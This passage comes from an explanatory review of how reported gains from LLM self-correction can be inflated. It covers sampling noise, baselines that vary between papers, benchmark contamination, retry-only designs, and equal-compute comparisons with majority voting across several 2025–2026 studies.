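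Changes between runs can look like self-correction. If the 35% refers to answers that switched between right and wrong, two runs would disagree on about 23% of the problems, because the chance that three runs are not unanimous is 1.5 times the chance that two runs disagree. With 105 problems, a second attempt without any critique would then repair about 12 answers and damage about 12. A paper that described only the repairs could present a dozen convincing examples of self-correction from a model that had merely answered again.

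### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical runs

Even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw, a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question, because the calculated probabilities can vary slightly between runs.

To calculate the probabilities, a computer adds many numbers and rounds after each step, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right, 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split the work into many parallel parts, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software version, the number of chips that share the model, and the other requests the server is handling.

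The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens for a single problem, so this has many chances to happen.

Scores can also vary between runs that use the same seed. Sun and colleagues ran each model repeatedly with each of 16 seeds on three benchmarks, which gave 48 tests per model. The smallest model's score stayed the same from the first run in 37 of the 48 tests. For the model with 14 billion parameters, the average was still changing between the eighth and sixteenth runs in 44 of them. Splitting models across two chips instead of one moved scores by less than 2 points, in no consistent direction.

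Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on five computing clusters with different chips. Scores on AIME 2024 differed between clusters by up to 8 points for Open-RS and up to 6 points for R1-Distill-7B. Part of this is random variation in sampling. If each cluster's score is an average over ten seeds, the group's default for this exam, sampling alone would typically produce a gap of 3 to 6 points between the best and worst of five clusters for Open-RS. The hardware probably contributed, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

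They also compared two widely used evaluation programs, which differ in how they prompt the model and extract its answer. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. That difference is 4 correct answers out of 90, which could easily be luck.

Wang calls fixing the seed or using a low temperature a brittle remedy because it works only for exactly the same model. It is even less useful in a test of self-correction, where the first and second prompts differ, so the same seed leads to unrelated answers.

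A low temperature can also lower the score. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1, accuracy changed by up to 15 points, and higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable results. If a researcher measures the baseline at temperature 0 and the new method at a higher temperature, some of the reported gain may come from the difference in temperature.

### One model, several baselines

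The baseline for the same model varies widely between papers, and random variation explains only a small part of this.

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Distill-1.5B to write a short critique after each step of its reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 27.9%, a relative gain of 59%. But the original model averaged 28.7% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests and 31.2% in Sun and colleagues' tests, both higher than the 27.9% reported after training.

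The most likely cause is the limit on answer length. Xu and colleagues let the model write up to 8,192 tokens per problem, while Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768. A model that reaches the limit before finishing usually gets no credit, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits clearly reduced scores. The comparison is still fair because the model had the same limit before and after training, but the gain may be smaller when the model has room to finish.

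The trained model still scored 27.9% when a different prompt had it solve problems without writing critiques. The benefit therefore came from the training, and writing critiques during the exam added nothing to the score. Xu and colleagues trained the model once, with one seed, because a full training run takes about five days on 16 GPUs. Their results therefore don't measure how much the score would vary between training runs.

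The gap is even wider for R1-Distill-7B. In *HintMR*, Hossain, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave small models step-by-step hints written by GPT-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model. R1-Distill-7B solved 6 of 29 AIME 2024 problems (20.7%) without hints and 20 with them, a relative gain of 233%. In the two larger evaluations, the model averaged 52.3% and 54.4% on the exam without hints. Hossain and colleagues ran models in compressed form where they could, and the model's answers without hints averaged only 929 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model. Compared with a baseline of 52.3%, the score with hints would be a gain of 32%.

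In a third example, both scores in the comparison differ between two evaluations. Oat-Zero is the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. On AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 20.7% for the original model and 28.0% for Oat-Zero, a relative gain of 35%. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, measured 10.8% and 34.0% for the same models on the same exam, a relative gain of 215%.

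| Model (without the new method) | Who tested it | Conditions | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Sun and colleagues | 64 attempts per problem | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 10 runs, limit of 32,768 tokens | 28.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Xu and colleagues | 8 attempts, limit of 8,192 tokens | 17.5% |
| R1-Distill-7B | Sun and colleagues | 64 attempts per problem | 54.4% |
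| R1-Distill-7B | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 10 runs, limit of 32,768 tokens | 52.3% |
| R1-Distill-7B | Hossain and colleagues | 1 run on 29 problems, short answers | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 10 runs, limit of 4,096 tokens | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yao, Cheng and Tan | temperature 0.6, repeated sampling | 10.8% |

The two most thorough evaluations agree to within 2.5 points for both R1-Distill models, so careful teams can reproduce each other's baselines. The low values come from setups with known differences. When a paper reports a large percentage gain on a well-known open model, readers can often check whether its baseline is plausible against scores reported elsewhere.

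Papers don't all use the same version of the AIME. Some versions online contain drawing code for every figure, while others leave out figures that the problem doesn't strictly need. Sun and colleagues found that this difference alone changed scores by up to 3.9 points, and models usually did better with the complete figures. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it changed scores by less than 2 points.

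Their largest effect came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science questions. Some evaluation programs always list the correct answer first. Changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer shifted scores by more than 5 points in most cases, and models did best when the correct answer came first. When Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment without changes, the same models' scores on this test changed by at most 0.7 points.

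### Gains that vanished and gains that held up

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested published training methods. They used one evaluation program on one type of rented machine and chose the best settings for each model. They ran each AIME exam and AMC 2023 ten times, and three larger mathematics benchmarks three times each. The table gives average scores on the two AIME exams and each method's relative gain over the model it started from.

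| Starting model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS2 | 28.7% to 31.3% (+9%) | 22.3% to 22.7% (+2%) |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 28.7% to 37.0% (+29%) | 22.3% to 30.3% (+36%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR | 20.7% to 30.7% (+48%) | 8.7% to 7.8% (−10%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 20.7% to 28.0% (+35%) | 8.7% to 8.8% (+1%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | SimpleRL-Zoo | 3.3% to 14.0% (+324%) | 0% to 4.3% (undefined) |
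| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | OpenThinker2 | 12.3% to 53.0% (+331%) | 7.3% to 41.0% (+462%) |

The three Open-RS models were originally reported to gain 10 to 15 points on the AIME, the AMC and a set of olympiad problems. In the retest, none was significantly better than R1-Distill-1.5B. The best of them on AIME 2024, Open-RS2, gained 2.6 points, which is less than one problem. The original gains were little more than the 8 points by which one Open-RS model's score had varied between computing clusters.

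DeepScaleR started from the same model and used the same general approach, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but its gain held up. It improved by 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025. Both gains are more than three standard errors over the ten runs, and it also scored higher on all four other benchmarks. The relative gain of about 30% is smaller than the headline gains in self-correction papers, but the evidence for it is much stronger because a similar improvement appeared on two separate sets of 30 AIME problems.

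SimpleRL-Zoo more than quadrupled the score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has learned to continue text but has had no training in following instructions. Over ten runs, the base version gave 10 right answers out of 300 and the trained version gave 42. Qwen's developers also publish an ordinary instruction-tuned version, which gave 37. Compared with that model, the gain is 14%, which is within the run-to-run noise. On AIME 2025, SimpleRL-Zoo scored 4.3%, below the instruction-tuned model's 7.3%.

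The 324% gain is accurate and shows that this training improves a base model, but it doesn't show whether the result should be used instead of the existing instruction-tuned model. Open Reasoner Zero started from the same base version and did outperform the instruction-tuned model. It scored 19.7% and 15.7% on the two AIME papers, against 12.3% and 7.3%, and was ahead on five of the six benchmarks.

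Some very large percentage gains held up fully on a new exam. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples (here, solutions written by stronger models), brought large gains on both exams. OpenThinker2 scored more than four times as high as the instruction-tuned model on each. A gain of 331% is therefore not suspicious in itself. Here it amounts to about 12 extra problems out of 30 on average, many times the run-to-run variation.

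OpenThinker2 did much better than its predecessor, OpenThinker, on both AIME papers and on AMC 2023, but it scored lower on MATH-500 (81.6%, down from 88.3%) and on the olympiad problems (46.9%, down from 55.6%). According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, the developers' announcement left out the tests on which it got worse. They suspect that the developers chose the training data in a way that suited the tests they were reporting.

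### What a second exam reveals

A gain that holds up over repeated runs on one exam can be absent from a single evaluation on another. LIMR, another reinforcement-learning method, gained 10 points on AIME 2024. Over ten runs, that is more than six standard errors, so random variation in the model's answers cannot explain it. On AIME 2025, LIMR scored 0.9 points below the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this and similar results as overfitting, meaning that training improved performance on the particular test or very similar problems but the improvement did not carry over.

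Hossain and colleagues provide an even sharper contrast. After their main experiment, they ran one model eight times on each exam with different seeds and reported the average and its standard error. The model was a version of R1-Distill-7B that they had trained to write hints, and here it solved the problems itself. Converted into right answers, the results are:

| Help given to the model | AIME 2024 (29 problems, 8 runs) | AIME 2025 (15 problems, 8 runs) |
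|---|---|---|
| None | 18.10% ± 0.86 (42 of 232) | 9.17% ± 1.22 (11 of 120) |
| Hints from GPT-5.2 | 46.55% ± 1.59 (108 of 232) | 8.34% ± 1.09 (10 of 120) |
| Hints from the trained small model | 29.31% ± 1.13 (68 of 232) | 0% ± 0 (0 of 120) |

GPT-5.2's hints raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 157% in relative terms, a difference of about 16 standard errors. On AIME 2025, the same kind of help led to one fewer right answer. Hossain and colleagues treat the small standard errors as a sign of stability in general, but those errors describe only benchmark accuracy.

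The zero in the last row shows that a standard error over runs can mislead. The model failed all 15 problems in all eight runs, so the spread is zero and the result looks like the most precise in the table. With no hints, the model solved 11. Hossain and colleagues write that the small model's hints never reduced performance on AIME 2025, but in their single-run results this same model had already fallen from 2 right answers to 0.

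GPT-5.2 wrote the AIME 2024 hints from full worked solutions, but it had only the final answers for AIME 2025, so those hints may have been worse. The AIME 2025 set also had only 15 problems, half the usual 30. The failure to carry over could come from the hints, the small number of problems, or the model's familiarity with the older exam, and the published results can't separate these causes.

The pattern also appears in the combined single-run results for all five models in the study. GPT-5.2's hints raised the total from 17 to 64 correct answers out of 145 on AIME 2024, a relative gain of 276%, and from 7 to 10 out of 75 on AIME 2025, a relative gain of 43%. Testing only on AIME 2024 would not have shown how heavily the gain depended on the exam year.

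### Contamination

One possible reason for a gap between the two exams is contamination, where a model's training data included the older problems or their solutions. The model can then recall an answer, or part of a method, that it could not have worked out.

Balunovic and colleagues tested over 50 models on contests from 2025 and compared the results with those on older contests. Many models did better on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, often by 10 to 20 points, and the researchers take this as a sign of contamination. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that 30 of their 33 models scored higher on the 2024 exam.

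A harder exam in 2025 would produce the same pattern, and Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the 2025 exam as more challenging. Researchers can't separate the two explanations by comparing years. They need new problems as difficult as the old ones.

Yao, Cheng and Tan tried to make such problems by changing the numbers. In one AMC 2023 problem, Alicia and Beth start 45 miles apart and cycle towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and the contestant must find how far Alicia has gone when they meet, which is 27 miles. In the new version, the speeds vary but still add up to 30, so if Alicia cycles at 10 miles per hour, the answer is 15. A model that understands the problem should solve both versions, while one that remembers the answer 27 should fail the new one. They could vary 37 of the 40 AMC problems, 24 of the 30 from AIME 2024 and 25 of the 30 from AIME 2025, and made up to five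 versions of each.

Scores for six models with 7 billion parameters dropped by an average of 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. The scoring was strict, giving credit for a problem only if the model solved every version of it. Such a score must fall even without memorisation. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of five versions solves all five only 33% of the time, which is 59% below its score on a single version.

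The researchers also publish a loose score, the average accuracy over all versions, which is the fairer comparison with the original exam. By this measure, the same six models' scores fell by an average of 15% on AMC 2023, 16% on AIME 2024 and 14% on AIME 2025. These are relative losses, so a model that starts at 30% falls by about 4 or 5 points.

All 13 models in the study had lower loose scores on all three tests. Memorisation is a plausible cause, but the new versions may also be slightly harder, because contest writers choose numbers that make the calculation work out neatly and random replacements may not. Four strong models lost 6 to 8% on AIME 2025, the newest of the exams, and only 0.2 to 2% on AMC 2023, the oldest. If contamination were the only cause, the older exam would probably show the larger drop, although the AMC is also easy enough for those models to solve nearly every version.

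The comparison can also underestimate memorisation. The AIME 2024 test has 126 questions, which is consistent with 24 problems in five versions each plus 6 unchanged problems. A model could still recall the answers to those six.

A few individual drops are too large to be noise. Oat-Zero fell from 34.0% to 22.3% on AIME 2024, with standard deviations of about 2 points on each score. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fell from 36.9% to 22.7% on AMC 2023. These two models also show what happens to a percentage gain when both of its scores may be inflated:

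| Test | Gain with the original numbers | Gain with changed numbers (loose score) |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 36.9% to 65.6% (+78%) | 22.7% to 54.4% (+140%) |
| AIME 2024 | 10.8% to 34.0% (+215%) | 7.9% to 22.3% (+182%) |
| AIME 2025 | 4.8% to 9.2% (+92%) | 3.2% to 8.4% (+163%) |

Training raised the AIME 2024 score by 23 points on the original problems, but by only 14 points when the numbers in the problems were changed. The relative gain hardly reflects this drop, because the baseline score fell too. On the other two tests, the relative gain rose when the numbers were changed, mostly because the starting model lost a larger share of its score than the trained model did.

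The effect of contamination on self-correction is harder to predict, because the same model gives both answers. If it recalls the answer on its first attempt, the baseline rises and there is less to correct. But a critique or a restatement of the problem may also prompt it to recall a solution it had missed, which would look like self-correction. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini's 200% gain started from a low baseline on AIME 2025, the exam it was less likely to have seen.

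## Controlled trials: self-correction against simply trying again

A gain that holds up across repeated runs and on a second exam may still have nothing to do with self-correction. Revising gives the model another attempt at the problem, which sometimes succeeds where the first one failed. To find out whether the critique helped, researchers have to compare self-correction with plain retries under the same rules and with the same amount of compute.

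### Where repeated revision settles

With repair rate r and damage rate d, one round of revision turns an accuracy of a into

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

Suppose both rates stay the same in every round. Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage cancel out, so that (1 − a)r = ad. Solving for a gives the level at which accuracy settles:

a* = r / (r + d)

Revision raises accuracy when it is below a* and lowers it when it is above a*. One round changes an accuracy of a to r + (1 − r − d)a, which leaves a* unchanged. Each round therefore multiplies the distance from a* by 1 − r − d, and this factor determines how quickly accuracy approaches a*.

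At DeepSeek V3.1's rates on Humanity's Last Exam (17% repaired, 63% damaged), accuracy would settle at 21.6%. The model reached 20% in one round, so further rounds would add less than 2 points in total. The formula for a* does not include the starting score, so a model that began with every answer right and revised at these rates would also end up at 21.6%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same upper bound on accuracy, r / (r + d), but call 1 − d the confidence level and r the critique score. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on eight datasets ranging from school mathematics to common sense. For each one, they estimated the two rates from a single round, predicted the accuracy over five rounds, and compared the prediction with the measured accuracy. Llama3-8B's accuracy stayed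 close to the prediction and approached the predicted limit without passing it. They also replaced the model's first answers to set its starting accuracy at levels from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points, and it converged to the same final accuracy each time.

In these experiments the "self-correction" prompt only repeated the question, so a rising curve that fits the theory doesn't show that the model found any of its mistakes.

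The assumption of constant rates can also fail. With constant rates, accuracy either moves steadily towards the limit or, if r and d add up to more than 1, swings from one side of it to the other by smaller and smaller amounts. Qwen-2.5-7B's Word Sorting score under SELF-THOUGHT fell four times in a row after its first jump, so its rates must have changed from round to round.

### How much a fresh attempt would repair

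If a revision is no more than a fresh attempt, the chance of repairing an item with success probability p is (1 − p)p. The average of this over all items is a(1 − a) − B, where B is the between-item variance. Dividing by the share of wrong answers gives the repair rate of a plain retry:

r = a − B / (1 − a)

B cannot be negative, so a plain retry repairs, on average, at most a fraction a of the wrong answers. A model with 40% accuracy would repair at most 40% of its errors on average, and fewer if some problems are much harder for it than others. The retry also makes equally many right answers wrong on average, so the expected accuracy stays at a. A repair rate well above the baseline accuracy therefore suggests that the second prompt does something another sample would not.

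By this measure, two of GPT-4o-mini's gains with SELF-THOUGHT are too large for plain retries to explain. It repaired 83% of its wrong answers on Game of 24, where its baseline was 39%, and all of them on Word Sorting, where its baseline was 55%. On AIME 2024, by contrast, it repaired 5 of 24 wrong answers (21%), close to its baseline of 20%. On AIME 2025, where the 200% gain occurred, it repaired only 4 of 28 (14%), with a baseline of 7%. If each of those 28 wrong answers had a 1 in 15 chance of being corrected on a second attempt, four or more would come out right about 11% of the time.

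We can't tell from a high repair rate alone whether the second prompt led the model to reason better or only to state its answer in a form the scorer can read.

### Retrying only the wrong answers

Some experiments let the model retry only the items it got wrong. This sets the damage rate to zero, and the formula becomes a + (1 − a)r. Accuracy cannot fall, and it rises if even one retry succeeds. It settles at r / (r + 0), or 100%.

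Suppose a model gets 2 of 30 problems right and has a 5% chance of solving each of the other 28 on a fresh attempt. One round of retries raises the average score to 3.4, a relative gain of 70% with no self-correction. The score at least doubles in 41% of such experiments. After five rounds the average score is 8.3, a gain of 317%. The whole gain comes from keeping the right answers and retrying only the wrong ones. If the model had to answer all 30 problems again with a 5% chance on each, it would average 1.5 right answers, fewer than it started with.

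Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that some earlier work reporting large improvements from self-correction had used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising. In their own experiment with GPT-3.5, revision using the answer key in this way removed 35% of the errors on GSM8K. One round of plain retries could in principle remove up to 76%, so the improvement is no evidence that GPT-3.5 had identified its mistakes.

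Renze and Guven (2024) used this design in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* to test nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from ten tests in subjects such as science, law and medicine, with 100 from each. Each model then retried the questions it had missed. In most versions, it first saw the correct answer and wrote itself guidance, such as general advice, an explanation of the error or a full solution. Software blanked out the answers in this guidance before the retry. The final score was the number of questions the model answered correctly on either attempt.

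Every type of reflection improved every model, with p below 0.001. But McNemar's test, which produced those p-values, compares the number of wrong answers corrected with the number of right answers made wrong, and the study's design didn't allow right answers to become wrong. With zero on that side, 11 corrections are enough for p < 0.001, whatever caused them. If a model misses 200 four-option questions and knows which option it chose, picking at random among the other three would correct about 67.

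Renze and Guven included a control in which each model got no guidance and learned only that its answer had been wrong. Every model still improved significantly. They suggest that the models may have worked more carefully the second time or moved on to their second most likely answer. Versions with fuller guidance did better than the control, so the reflections helped, though Renze and Guven note that an explanation written with the right answer in view can hint at that answer indirectly. The useful comparison is between guided and unguided retries, because the unguided ones already include whatever the model gains from knowing that it was wrong.

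*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) makes that comparison for eight small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on two sets of school mathematics problems, two multiple-choice tests and a set of yes-or-no questions about sport. After a wrong answer, the model saw its own reasoning and the correct answer, wrote a hint of one to three sentences that did not give the answer away, and tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, although every retry was on a question the model had missed.

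In a control experiment, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan replaced the hint with a statement that the previous answer was wrong. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.45 points, more than half the gain with hints. The control covered 31 of the 40 combinations of model and test. In it, the models were asked only for a final answer, whereas they reasoned step by step after a hint. A retry with full reasoning might have come closer to the gain with hints.

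Gains in the control experiment averaged 0.9 points on the mathematics problems, which have countless possible answers, and 3.7 points on the tests with only a few options. A model that learns its answer to a yes-or-no question was wrong can switch to the right one without any reasoning.

### Equal tokens: the July 2026 trial

Neither of these studies accounts for the compute used by the extra calls. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested seven methods against majority voting, using three open models from the Qwen2.5 family with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. No method received feedback on whether an answer was right.

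Mirzaei compared each method with voting at the same number of tokens. The model first wrote 16 independent answers to every question, and votes over random subsets of 1 to 16 answers gave a curve of accuracy against tokens. Mirzaei then counted all the tokens the model wrote under each method, including critiques, and read off the accuracy that voting reaches with that number. Mirzaei compared the two approaches question by question, with 95% intervals and a correction for testing several methods at once.

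Two of the methods revise a single answer. Self-Refine ran for three rounds of critique and revision. Reflexion, a 2023 method, has the model judge its own answer and, if it decides the answer is wrong, write down what to do differently and try again. Mirzaei also ran a version of Reflexion, called forced Reflexion here, that always completes three rounds.

| Model | Test | One answer | Self-Refine | Voting, same tokens | Forced Reflexion | Voting, same tokens |
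|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3B | GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

Voting beat both Self-Refine and Forced Reflexion in all six settings, by 3.6 to 10.1 points. The third column shows that Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer in five of the six settings, although it used about five or six times as many tokens. Forced Reflexion never scored higher than a single answer. Neither method would have shown a gain even in the usual comparison, which ignores token use.

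In multi-agent debate, three copies of the model read one another's solutions and revise their own. With the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, debate did better than a single answer but worse than voting with the same number of tokens. Debate scored 86.7%, a single answer 83.3%, and voting 89.0%.

Across the 36 comparisons, a method was significantly worse than voting in ten and significantly better in none. Only two of those ten results remain significant after a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons. A method did better than voting in six comparisons, though not significantly, and in all six it used about as many tokens as a single answer. With 150 questions, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about 5 or 6 points or more, so it does not rule out smaller benefits.

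Another method has the model write eight answers and pick the one it considers best. To separate the effect of self-judgement from that of extra tokens, Mirzaei compared this with a majority vote over the same eight answers. Majority voting scored higher by 8.0 and 11.3 points with the smallest model, 5.3 and 17.3 with the middle one, and 2.0 and 1.3 with the largest, where the difference was no longer significant. The gap narrowed because the largest model nearly always picked the majority answer. In the few cases where it chose differently and one of the two answers was right, the majority answer was right more often.

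With the original version of Reflexion, the smallest model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never reflected or retried. It still scored 74.0% on GSM8K, tied for the highest of the seven methods, and used almost the fewest tokens. A reader who saw only the final scores could wrongly attribute that result to reflection.

Voting's advantage on MATH-500 comes partly from a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Long solutions hit the limit before reaching the final answer, which makes a single-answer method miss the question but removes only one vote from a majority vote. Mirzaei repeated the analysis on the 109 questions that the largest model had finished with every method. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, and letting the model pick the best answer moved from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 points ahead. The token limit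 doesn't explain the results on GSM8K, where the scorer could read every answer and Self-Refine and forced Reflexion still lost all six comparisons.

Mathematics also favours voting, as Mirzaei points out. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it can't find a majority among eight summaries of a book. Self-Refine's designers meant it largely for open-ended writing, where a critique can improve a text in many small ways.

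### The August 2026 trial with the opposite result

A month later, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Refining Over Resampling* that refining answers before voting beats voting alone. The model writes eight answers, then puts each through four rounds of continuing or rewriting the solution, criticising it and correcting it. A vote over the eight refined answers decides the final one. They tested four open models on both AIME papers, an AMC test, a set of olympiad problems and MATH-500, and compared the method with a vote over eight ordinary answers.

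| Model | Vote over 8 answers | Vote over 8 refined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 24.9% |

These are averages over the five tests. The gains are large, and refinement did at least as well as voting in 19 of the 20 individual comparisons.

Mirzaei gave both sides the same number of tokens, while Bilal and colleagues gave both sides eight samples. Refining each sample takes 12 more calls, so their method uses 104 calls per problem, while the vote uses 8. If eight samples take eight times as much computation as one answer, their published computing figures imply that refinement took about 6 times as much computation as voting with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 21 to 34 times as much with the other three models. Bilal and colleagues write that this is not a direct equal-budget comparison.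 A fair comparison would need a vote over a hundred or more answers, which they did not run. Wan and colleagues' comparison of SELF-THOUGHT with voting had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

The larger vote would not necessarily win. Mirzaei's voting curves flatten quickly. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 73.0% on MATH-500 using about five answers' worth of tokens, and only 74.4% using 16 answers' worth. Bilal and colleagues argue that extra samples mostly repeat the same few lines of reasoning. On AIME 2024, they found about 1.2 distinct approaches among 2 answers and about 2.5 among 32.

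The methods also differ. Mirzaei's Self-Refine revises one answer and returns it, so a revision that makes a correct answer wrong lowers the score. Bilal and colleagues revise eight answers and then take a vote, which can discard an answer spoiled by revision. When they analysed single answers, they found that corrections did more harm than good for some models in some rounds, which agrees with Mirzaei's results. Neither trial compared a vote over refined answers with an ordinary vote that used the same amount of compute.

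The largest gain was on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, where voting gave 29.4% and refinement 58.0%, a relative gain of 97%. This gain may also reflect which version of the model was used. Mirzaei's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 47.3% on 150 of the same questions with a single answer, and 58.0% with a plain vote over eight, the same as Bilal and colleagues' refined score. Mirzaei used the instruction-tuned version. Bilal and colleagues don't describe theirs as instruction-tuned, so they may have used the base version. The refinement rounds would then have given it extra chances to produce a finished, readable answer.

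An experiment without the critique step supports the same conclusion. The small model still scored 55.6% when the corrector saw only the earlier reasoning, so the critique accounts for 2.4 of the 28.6 points by which the method beat the vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger starting model, gained 2.6 points in total on MATH-500, of which the critique accounted for 1.2.

Very few answers on the AIME were correct. Over both papers and all four models, voting produced 10 right answers out of 240 and refinement produced 19, a relative gain of 90%. A single answer at temperature 0, which is also a reasonable baseline, produced 13, so refinement's gain over it is 46%, about half as large.

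### CorrectBench: many methods, no retry control

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* by Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) makes a broader comparison. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, tests 11 correction methods on models ranging from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over the models, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.56% to 40.69% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and from 75.12% to 81.77% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

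The relative gains are 119% and 9%, but the error reduction is 27% in both cases.

The GPQA baseline is suspiciously low. The questions normally have four options, so blind guessing would score 25%, but first answers averaged less than that, and three of the models started below 10%. Either the models had to answer without seeing the options, or many first answers contained no choice that the scorer accepted. In the second case, some of the 22-point gain would come from later answers being in a form the scorer could read.

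Other results vary widely by method. Reflexion without outside tools lowered GSM8K accuracy from 86.46% to 67.64%. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that check its first response, raised it to 92.23%. A single call with an instruction to reason step by step gave almost the same accuracy, 91.96%.

Tie and colleagues also measured repair and damage directly, finding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and damaged 7.5% of right ones on three of the hardest datasets. If the correction were repeated at these rates, accuracy would settle at 84%. However, the answers came from "different models", so Claude was apparently checking the work of weaker models as well as its own. That is easier than self-correction, because a strong model can often solve problems that a weaker one got wrong.

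CorrectBench has no baseline that samples several answers and votes. On 150 MATH problems, one ordinary answer used an average of 791 tokens and scored 68.5%, while Chain-of-Verification used 2,019 tokens, about as many as two or three ordinary answers, and scored 75.0%. Without a voting baseline of similar length, the 6.5-point gain could come from the verification questions or from the extra text.

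### Where revision works: answers a model can check

Stav and colleagues asked which kinds of task suit self-correction. They ran five models on SAT puzzles, Humanity's Last Exam, three word games and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The models were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model (Gemini 3 Pro on some test sets and 2.5 Pro on others). Each test set had between 200 and about 500 items. On the SAT puzzles and the games, the model revised its answer in one step. On Humanity's Last Exam and BBEH, it wrote a critique first. Stav and colleagues compared first and revised answers item by item, using McNemar's test for accuracy and two paired tests for game scores.

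Finding values that satisfy every clause of a SAT puzzle, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false", can be very hard, but checking them takes one pass through the list. The 66% average error reduction on SAT comes from significant gains by all five models on 234 puzzles. The published shares of repaired and damaged items give these rates:

| Model | SAT: right at first | SAT: repaired | SAT: damaged | Humanity's Last Exam: right at first | Repaired | Damaged |
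|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 0% | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 68% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 58% | 0.7% | 16.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97% | 100% | 0% | 34% | 16% | 27% |

The damage rates differed between the two tests. On SAT, the models kept almost all their right answers because they could check them. These checks served the same purpose as the answer key in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and here a user would benefit too. On Humanity's Last Exam, four of the five models abandoned at least half of their right answers.

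The SAT repair rates are less remarkable. A plain retry can repair at most a share of the errors equal to the baseline accuracy, and only Mistral Large clearly exceeded that limit, repairing 50% of its errors against a baseline accuracy of 35%. Of the other four models, Gemini Pro had only seven errors to repair and the rest were below the limit. Their gains could come from recognising a wrong answer and trying again, without identifying what had gone wrong. A program can check a SAT answer instantly, so the natural baseline is to sample new answers until one passes. Stav and colleagues included no such baseline and ran every model at temperature 0, and they list both as limits of the study. The prompts also differed, since only the second included an instruction to check each clause in turn. Adding that instruction to the first prompt might have captured some of the gain.

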